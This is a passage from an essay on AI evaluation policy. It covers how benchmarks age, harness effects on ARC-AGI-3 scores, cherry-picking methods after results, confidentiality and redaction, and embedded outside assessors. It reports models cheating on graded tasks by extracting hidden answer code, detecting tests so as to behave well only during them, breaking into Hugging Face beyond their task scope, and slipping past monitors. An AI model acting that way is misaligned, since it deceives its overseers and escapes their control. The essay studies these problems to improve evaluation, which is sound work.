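A year later, while NIST was drafting a standard for testing AI systems, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote again. Its main point was that nobody can fully specify a general-purpose model's abilities and risks in advance, and it did not repeat the argument that methods go out of date. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so it is fairly easy to specify a test for it. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its makers may not know beforehand which of its abilities are dangerous.

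The Forum therefore asked for an appendix to the standard with separate guidance on general-purpose models, and wanted NIST to submit that guidance to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It even asked for "clear protocols" for finding domain experts and involving them throughout testing.

Two months after Anthropic's warning, the Forum, the industry's joint body, was helping a government agency write a testing standard. It recommended that the standard draw on the Forum's technical reports, which would suit its members, who had helped develop the practices those reports describe. But the letter is poor evidence that developers oppose standards in general.

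### How quickly tests age

The best-documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model scores well only if it finishes in about as few moves as a person would. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the person's moves to the model's, so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%. ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning, so a high score is not direct evidence of a dangerous ability. Its results are still useful because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, publishes the conditions behind each score.

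One of those conditions is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers from one move to the next and which tools it can use. At the launch in March 2026, every model received the same short prompt and no tools, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, the foundation was using two harnesses, defined in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

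| 2026 | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official, no tools |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Official, on the public games |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own settings, on the public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
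| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at launch. The foundation reported the spring figure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and The Decoder reported the score for Opus 5. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the foundation's announcement of the November results and Samuel Albanie's verdict that "arc-agi-3 is dead". Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% score depended on the adapter.

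Anthropic's phrase "within months" was accurate. A model went from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, which is shorter than the time between the signing of New York's RAISE Act and its effective date.

Some of that rise came from the harness. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A method can therefore become outdated because its questions are too easy, or because the software around them no longer suits the models.

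At least one safety test has become saturated too. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Its predecessor, Sol, scored 78.5%, according to the blogger Simon Willison. A related test, ExploitGym, is far from saturated, with Astra scoring 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Developers can therefore replace a saturated test with a harder one, if one exists.

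Keeping the questions secret slows this ageing but does not stop it. The hidden questions in the two earlier ARC tests closely resembled the published ones, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours, which was not in the prompt. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, but models still caught up within months.

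### How an old test can make a model look safe

A top score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as 100% on ExploitBench, is still a warning, even though the test cannot measure how much better the next model is at hacking. But tests that go out of date in other ways make models look safer than they are.

An outdated harness can make a model look less capable than it is. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter. If the benchmark had tested a dangerous ability, and any score under 50% had counted as safe, the model would have looked safe with the Standard harness and very dangerous with the Provider Adapter. Under a law that required the older setup, testers would have kept getting the reassuring score.

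OpenAI looked for a fault in the harness because Sol's low score puzzled its staff. Developers have a good reason to investigate a low score on a reasoning test, since it makes their product look bad. They have much less reason to ask whether the setup held the model back on a bioweapons test, where a low score allows the launch to go ahead. A plan for testing dangerous abilities should therefore require the strongest setup the developer knows of, including the settings in its own products.

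Tests of good behaviour carry a different risk, since a model may detect the test and behave well only during it. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The new model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The scores would also be similar if alignment had not changed, so this is only an inference, but the increased signs of test detection make it reasonable.

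A fixed set of tests can also miss a danger altogether. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A list of tests fixed by law in June would not have included this one. The new test may also go out of date quickly, because a later model cannot score better than Astra did, and a perfect result could just mean that the model has learned to recognise the test.

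### Three meanings of "fixed"

There is strong evidence that tests go out of date, but it counts against a fixed protocol only if "fixed" means that the tests must stay the same for a long time. People use the word in at least three ways.

Anthropic's objection is convincing against a law that fixes tests and methods for years. Such a law would by now require developers to run tests that the best models have already mastered, in setups that don't show all that those models can do. Microsoft made a similar complaint about locking in methods when the EU was drafting its code. However, none of the three American state laws names a test that developers must run. A government that wanted to name tests could leave the list to an agency with the power to change it quickly. Demis Hassabis has suggested updating tests every quarter.

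A developer can also fix its plan for a single round of testing, which lasts days or weeks, so tests that go out of date over months will rarely do so before the round ends. Staff may still discover a better setting halfway through, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, or find that a test is faulty. The developer therefore needs a way to change the plan, but it can still start with one. This also answers the Forum's point about unforeseen abilities. If a model does something surprising during testing, the developer can add a test for it and say in the report that the test was an addition.

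A reporting standard fixes only which facts to report, and readers need those facts however old the test is. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, takes much the same view. He told The Decoder that companies' use of different settings creates a "potential parity issue", but that he finds this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Even a list of facts to report can go slightly out of date. A list from a few years ago might not include whether the harness preserved the model's reasoning, or how the testers counted answers that the model got by cheating. Both now make a large difference to scores. But adding new items does not make the older ones wrong, and a report that follows last year's list is still useful.

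### Choosing the method after seeing the result

A plan written beforehand stops people from changing the method to suit the result, which they may do without any dishonesty.

Suppose a team plans to run a test ten times in the week before a launch, but a computing fault spoils three of the runs. Everyone else at the company is ready to release the model, so the team reports an average over five runs instead of repeating the work.

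Five runs may be enough for a decent average, but seven good runs remained, and there are 21 ways to choose five of them. Suppose the seven scores were 54, 57, 59, 61, 62, 64 and 67, and any average under 60 counts as safe. All seven average 60.6, while the five lowest average 58.6 and the five highest 62.6. A report that gives "an average of five runs" could therefore support either conclusion, and a reader who never saw the original plan would have no reason to ask about the other runs.

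Choosing between whole setups gives a developer more room. Imagine that a model really is above a danger threshold, but that each of five setups has a 20% chance of giving a score below it by luck. A developer that commits to one setup beforehand has a 20% chance of a falsely reassuring result. If it tries all five and then chooses, it needs only one low score. When the five results are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

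1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 0.672, or about 67%.

The chance is 36% with two setups and 89% with ten. This can happen without anyone falsifying a score, and the staff may sincerely believe that the setup with the low score was the best one.

Real setups are not independent, because they share a model and usually the questions too. If their results always rose and fell together, trying five would not help the developer, and the chance would stay at 20%. For most tests, the true figure is probably between 20% and the figure for independent setups. It also depends on how much the setups differ, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest they can differ a lot.

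The developer could instead commit in advance to using the highest of the five scores. A dangerous model would then look safe only if all five scores fell below the line, which would happen about once in 3,000 rounds if the errors were independent. But a single score above the line would make a safe model look dangerous, and with the same 20% chance of error in each setup, this would happen 67% of the time. A developer might reasonably reject that many false alarms and choose another rule, such as averaging the scores. It can balance the two errors sensibly only if it chooses the rule before seeing the scores.

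A June 2026 evaluation shows how much one decision can matter. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR had to decide how to treat those attempts.

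| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so readers can be fairly confident that METR did not choose the 11.3-hour estimate after seeing the alternatives. METR also published the other two estimates, and it considers none of the three a robust measurement.

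The standard rule also gave the most reassuring of the three estimates. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the work properly, but a model that breaks into the grading system has shown a different ability. Choosing a rule in advance prevents people from picking the answer they like, but the rule can still be wrong. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other models partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

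### Ways to change a protocol openly

A developer can answer the objection that testing methods go out of date by making changes that readers can follow, most simply through dated amendments to the protocol. In the example of the spoiled runs, the amendment would record that a fault had ruined three of the ten runs, that the team would report all seven of the others, and that nobody had yet looked at the average. The last point matters most, because a change made before anyone has seen a score cannot be a response to it. Drug researchers have long used such amendments.

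The International Network asks testers to keep a log of changes. This log would serve as a set of dated amendments if each entry gave the date and the scores staff had already seen. A company could still backdate a private log, so it should send each amendment, or a hash of it, to someone outside the company the same day.

Elicitation is harder to fit into this scheme. Staff have to try a prompt, look at the score and try again, and listing dozens of these changes as amendments would tell readers very little. The International Network also warns that the adjustments can fit the particular questions too closely. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The usual solution is to adjust the setup on practice questions, record the final version, and then run it once on questions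 that the staff have not used. The plan needs to specify only that last step in advance.

Version numbers help when a test or its setup changes between releases, because without them people compare scores that aren't comparable. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the Provider Adapter and Sol had not. Constantin (2026) admits in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that her own publication, The Next Web, made the same comparison. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

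The foundation had labelled both of Astra's scores properly, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* identifies the two harnesses, but the labels got lost as the scores spread. A version number works better as part of the test's name, so that nobody can quote the score without it. Reports need version numbers too. Constantin notes that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch, and anyone who had copied the earlier figures would need to know which edition of the report they came from.

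A government or company that names a test in its policy can set an expiry date, such as one year, so that the policy doesn't keep requiring the test after it stops being useful. The test would lapse on that date unless somebody renewed it. For ARC-AGI-3, though, a year would have been too long. If a policy had adopted the test in March 2026, the requirement would have run until March 2027, six months after a model scored 99.9%.

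A limit based on scores would respond faster. A rule might require a replacement test as soon as any model scores above 75%. On ExploitBench, Sol's 78.5% would have triggered the search for a harder test before Astra reached 100%. A limit of 90% would have given no warning, because no score fell between Sol's and Astra's. The old test should stay in use until the new one is ready. Otherwise a developer could benefit from letting a test expire, because it would face no test in the meantime.

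When a new test replaces an old one, the developer can run both on the same release and report both results. Readers can then see how much of a change in scores comes from the test. ARC Prize did something similar with GPT-6 Astra by running the model with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
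| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The difference changes from row to row, so readers can't convert an old score into a new one by adding a fixed number of points. Reporting both tests for one release shows readers where the break is, but it doesn't join the two series of scores into one. Running the previous model on the new test makes the comparison more useful. OpenAI did this when it gave its new test of overreaching to both Sol and Astra.

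The plan also has to state which result counts if the old and new tests disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the developer can decide afterwards, running both tests gives it a second chance at a reassuring score. With the odds in the earlier example, this raises its chance of getting one from 20% to 36%. Until the old test is retired, the more worrying result should count, unless the developer recorded a specific fault in the test that produced it before seeing the score.

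## The objection that methods and models are confidential

A dated amendment helps readers only if the developer publishes it, and developers say that some details of their tests are confidential. Anita Chen of Google has argued that submitting a model for evaluation may conflict with privacy, security and the protection of trade secrets. Google and Microsoft made similar complaints about the EU code. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

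The objection holds for a fact if publishing it would reveal a secret and harm somebody, and if the developer could not prevent the harm by leaving out a detail or showing the fact to fewer people. Whether a fact meets these conditions varies a lot, because "confidential" covers at least four kinds of information.

### Who would be harmed

Trade secrets about how a company built its model are valuable because rivals do not have them. Suppose a developer spends a year finding a mix of training data that makes its models much better at long tasks. A competitor who read about the mix in a model report could copy it without doing the research, and the developer would lose part of its lead. Customers might well gain, since more companies could sell them a better model. Anthropic has also given a less commercial reason for secrecy, which is that such information could speed up other AI developers.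 That is a real concern for anyone who thinks the industry is moving too fast, but it justifies the same secrecy as the commercial reason, so an outsider cannot tell which reason motivates a developer.

Publishing held-out test questions makes the test less reliable for every developer, government and researcher who uses it, including those who had no part in the decision to publish.

Some material belongs to a contractor or a test supplier. If a company wrote 300 laboratory questions and charges developers to use them, a developer that published them would destroy the company's product and probably breach its contract. The owner's consent would avoid this harm, so a developer that cites a supplier's rights should be able to say whether it asked for consent.

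Finally, some details would weaken the company's own security, such as which requests its filters fail to catch or how an intruder might reach the files that contain a model. The victims could include customers and anyone whom a thief harmed with a stolen model. General descriptions are much safer. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a public document that covers, among other things, how the company protects its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. (Facts about weapons or hacking methods that are dangerous whichever company publishes them raise a separate objection.)

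### What a test report would give away

The table matches these kinds of secret with the main items on a reporting list such as STREAM.

| Reporting item | How the company built the model | Held-out questions | A supplier's material | Company security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | No | No | No | No |
| Number of runs | No | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty of the score | No | No | No | No |
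| Grading method | No | Only the answer key | Only the answer key | No |
| Model version tested | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Elicitation details | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Example question | No | Yes, if it is still in use | Yes, if the supplier owns it | Rarely |

The first four items reveal almost nothing confidential, so confidentiality is not a good reason to omit all four. For example, a developer can report, without publishing the correct answers, that two biologists marked every answer and agreed 90% of the time.

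The model version is a little more sensitive. A developer may have tested an unfinished version whose name or date would reveal the developer's release plans, or one with an unannounced training method. But readers mainly need to know how the tested version differed from the one they can use. A description such as "an earlier version of the released model, with its safeguards removed" would give them most of this, and rivals already assume that such versions exist.

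Elicitation is the only item with a "sometimes" in every column. The prompts may include worked examples taken from a held-out test, the software may belong to a contractor, and the method of removing a model's safeguards could help someone remove another model's. Fine-tuning data might reveal how the company trains its products. But much of what a reader needs is less specific: how many attempts the model had, how long each lasted, which tools it could use, whether staff fine-tuned it, and whether the software preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI published that last detail about ARC-AGI-3 when preserving the reasoning almost tripled its model's score. It is hard to see why the same kind of detail would be a trade secret in a report on a biology test.

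Confidentiality justifies a company in withholding some prompts, code and data, but not in describing its methods only as "state-of-the-art elicitation".

### Why test questions have to stay secret

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published test is likely to leak into the training data even if nobody intends to cheat. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case of apparent memorisation in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones.

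A small calculation shows how a leak can change a safety decision. Suppose that a model can really answer 45% of the questions on a test and that any score under 60% counts as safe. If 30% of the questions, chosen at random, have leaked and the model has memorised the answers, its expected score is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.615, or 61.5%.

When the questions on a test of a dangerous ability leak, a model that has memorised them looks more dangerous than it is. Once people know about the leak, a developer can blame memorisation for any high score, including one that reflects a real danger. A developer that had the questions could also train its model to get them wrong. Either way, the test stops being useful evidence, and replacing it may take experts months.

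Keeping questions secret is harder with AI models than with people. Truong and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Someone who takes the SAT will forget most of the questions, but a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send the company the full text of every question. The company could store that text and train on it, deliberately or by accident.

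SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, protects its private tests in several ways. It does not give developers the solutions, and it reports only overall scores, so a company cannot tell which questions its model got wrong. Its contracts forbid developers from training on any part of the tests. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make it easier to find out whether a test has leaked. It also keeps one set of questions entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest.

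In the example above, the model would score about 61.5% on the partly leaked set and 45% on the reserved set. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 16.5-point gap would be strong evidence of a leak. With only 50 reserved questions, the standard error would be nearly 8 points and the evidence much weaker. A tester therefore has to keep back a fairly large share of its best questions, which takes a lot of effort that publishing them would waste.

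This is the most convincing part of the confidentiality objection, because the harm is well documented and falls on the people the test is meant to protect. It is weaker when the developer wrote the test, because the test is then secret from everybody except the company that trains the model, and readers have to trust that the company did not train on it. A developer that relies heavily on this argument has a good reason to use at least some questions that an outside body owns.

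### Publishing the design without the questions

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining results into one score. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public.

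The SAT already works much like this. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. When NIST tests face recognition software, it also keeps the images secret, often even after a round has finished, but publishes its procedures and each vendor's results. Vendors cannot tune their products to the images, and buyers can still compare the products.

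SEAL, a set of leaderboards run by Scale AI, is at the other extreme and keeps its questions and much of its design private. Truong and colleagues accept that this protects the tests from contamination, but they worry that a business that both runs tests and sells services to model developers could favour its customers, and that outsiders could not detect this without seeing the design.

For a biology test, a developer could publish the skill tested, the question writers' qualifications, the proportion of questions on each broad topic, and the results of any study comparing scores with laboratory performance. It could also publish a retired question as an example, or an unused one that the same experts wrote to the same specification. A company might choose an unusually impressive example, but an external assessor who has seen the whole test can confirm that it is typical.

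The scoring rule is a harder case. Truong and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about it, since they include it in the private content but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things a benchmark should make public. Their argument for secrecy comes from economic theory. If an outside body rewards high scores and the developer does not know how much each part of the test counts, the developer has to improve at everything instead of concentrating on the parts worth the most. This makes sense for a public leaderboard, but a developer testing its own model chooses the scoring rule and the danger threshold itself, so secrecy hides them only from the reader. The report should therefore state how the score is calculated and what score would count as dangerous, though the answer key can stay private.

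### Redaction with reasons

When a document contains real secrets, the simplest remedy is to publish it with those parts removed. California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

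This rule is sensible because a reader can see that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator can check the original later. But the developer decides what is necessary, at least until somebody challenges it, and does not have to state whether its conclusions depend on the missing text.

Independent assessors have begun to fill the second gap. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove a result because it is unfavourable. If a report contains redactions, SecureBio states whether they materially affect the conclusions. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals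 had not affected the conclusions or the tone.

An assessor can also review a company's redactions of its own report. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage, and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons were sound. If an assessor is already reading the full document, a developer could get such a review with little extra work. The published note could be short, as in this invented example: "We have removed the fine-tuning data, which is a trade secret. An outside reviewer has read the full text and agrees that the data does not change our conclusion."

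### What Anthropic's public risk report left out

Anthropic wrote a full version of its August 2026 risk report and published a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the full version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

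Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. An account of how a model slipped past a monitor could help someone else do the same, while an account of a monitor working properly is usually harmless. Security redactions can therefore easily bias a report toward optimism, even if every cut is justified. Readers tend to treat a redacted report as merely incomplete and may miss this bias.

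The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also shows how to correct the bias, by telling readers which way the hidden examples pointed without describing any of them. This is more informative than calling the redactions "material", and of very little use to a rival or an attacker. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review under the terms then in force, but made no redactions.

Another part of the same risk report had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration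 of 1.97.

The difference matters because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Some of the figures behind the estimate may have been commercially sensitive, but it is much harder to argue that the uncertainty was, since "probably a little under two, but possibly more" would have given competitors almost no more information than "not yet by a factor of 2".

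### Confidential filing and graded access

A developer can avoid publishing a secret by giving the complete document to a regulator. SB 53 already includes a version of this. Normally every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office receives the summaries confidentially, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

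Filing confidentially with a regulator addresses the fear that competitors will read the report, and it works for test plans as well as results. It helps the public only if someone at the regulator has the time and knowledge to read the filings. If the regulator merely stored them, they would be useful mostly after something had gone wrong. If it also published a short statement after each filing, confirming for instance that the developer had followed its plan, the public would have an attestation.

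Outside testers need access to the model as well as documents, and that access can expose more than a report would. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
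| AL2 | See some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Substantial | A release with a large gain in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect the model's internal workings fully and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

The levels would suit a plan that screens every release quickly and runs a full round only occasionally, since most releases would need only AL1.

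The paper takes the developers' worries seriously and cites research in which people used word probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, so even AL2 can reveal a trade secret. Testers who can fine-tune a model and study its filters could learn how to get round them. People who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The suggested safeguards include non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of which files a tester opened, and rooms on the company's premises where reviewers can read documents but not take them away.

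Charnock and colleagues conclude that such measures, which other industries use routinely, can probably control the risks. This seems right for documents and accounts, but less certain for what people remember. They also admit that some of the more ambitious technical tools for examining a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

Thieves can target assessors too. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, somebody systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. A developer is therefore entitled to demand strong security from an assessor before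 sharing secrets, but it could reasonably refuse all access on this ground only if no assessor could meet the standard.

A demanding standard might include precautions like METR's own. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and what its unreleased model can do, and they discuss the work under a codename.

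### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers let assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access", and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its subsequent agreements with four organisations.

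| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and its four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
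| Delay | In practice, a week between the end of METR's first long assessment and its report | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic can no longer veto the publication of METR's reviews, as it could only a few months earlier. This is the biggest change on Anthropic's side and the main point of Boero's (2026) report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

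OpenAI's assessors have more specific tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers who know what an assessor could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow review for a complete one.

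In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did it voluntarily. A limited scope protects secrets better, since a team studying deception tests doesn't need to see the next model's training data, but it also lets the company decide which questions outsiders may ask.

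METR now works with both companies, so the worry about know-how is more than theoretical. Staff also move between assessors and developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and any company that gives assessors this much access will probably need similar rules.

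The best evidence so far of how these redaction rights work comes from a study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could publish that estimate and its overall conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

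According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding the research back. A competitor would want this information, so the claim of a trade secret is believable. But it describes how Anthropic does research, and a report on a biology benchmark would contain no such information. A developer can therefore have many secrets to protect and still have no reason to withhold the number of times it ran a test.

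It also suggests that "narrow" redactions can remove a lot. Almost any informative fact about how a company makes progress could help a rival, so this reason for redacting has no obvious limit. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. They also know that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

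METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers cannot know whether it would have objected more strongly if that access were not at risk. Bank examiners do not have this problem, because a bank cannot refuse to be examined the following year.

An assessor can reduce the pressure by writing its complete report before discussing any redactions. METR did this in a pilot with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. If the assessor also filed a hash of the private report with a regulator, nobody could soften the original undetected during the negotiations.

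The company and the assessor could send any disputed redaction to a third-party reviewer who is bound to secrecy and has no say over the assessor's future access. A company with a real trade secret would risk little, since the reviewer could read the passage and agree to remove it. The company would lose only the final say over its own secrets, and the assessor could dispute a redaction without risking its access.

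## The objection that published details could help attackers

Developers have a stronger argument for withholding facts that could help attackers than for withholding trade secrets. Publishing a fact from a biology or hacking test could harm people who have nothing to do with the company, while the loss from publishing a trade secret falls mostly on the developer. Nobody can take back a dangerous fact once it is public. But the argument is also easy to misuse, because a company can call a fact dangerous and refuse to explain why on the grounds that the explanation would be dangerous too.

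The objection assumes that testing a model for dangerous abilities produces dangerous information, that a detailed report would reveal some of it, and that attackers could use it to do something they could not already do. The first assumption is plainly true, since a test of weapons knowledge needs an answer key. Whether the other two are true depends on which details the report includes.

### Four ways a report could help an attacker

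A model report could create an information hazard, a true fact that helps someone do harm, in several ways:

- It may contain dangerous technical knowledge, such as a correct answer to a question about making a weapon.
- It may show which model is worth misusing, for example by comparing how often several companies' models refuse harmful requests.
- It may reveal how safeguards fail, such as what kind of request gets past a filter.
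- It may draw attention to a threat that attackers had overlooked, which specialists call an attention hazard.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of attention hazards. American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, and Japan took the 1920s international ban on such weapons as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful.

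An ordinary model report probably adds little to this risk. Developers already discuss biological weapons openly in their safety policies, and anyone can look up which model is the most capable. Technical knowledge and details of safeguard failures are more worrying because an attacker could use them directly.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about four products of testing: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models deliberately trained to be dangerous. Someone could fine-tune another model on a test dataset, or use an elicitation technique to get dangerous help from a similar model. A result could be hazardous merely by showing that something was possible. The paper repeats a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that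 it was possible.

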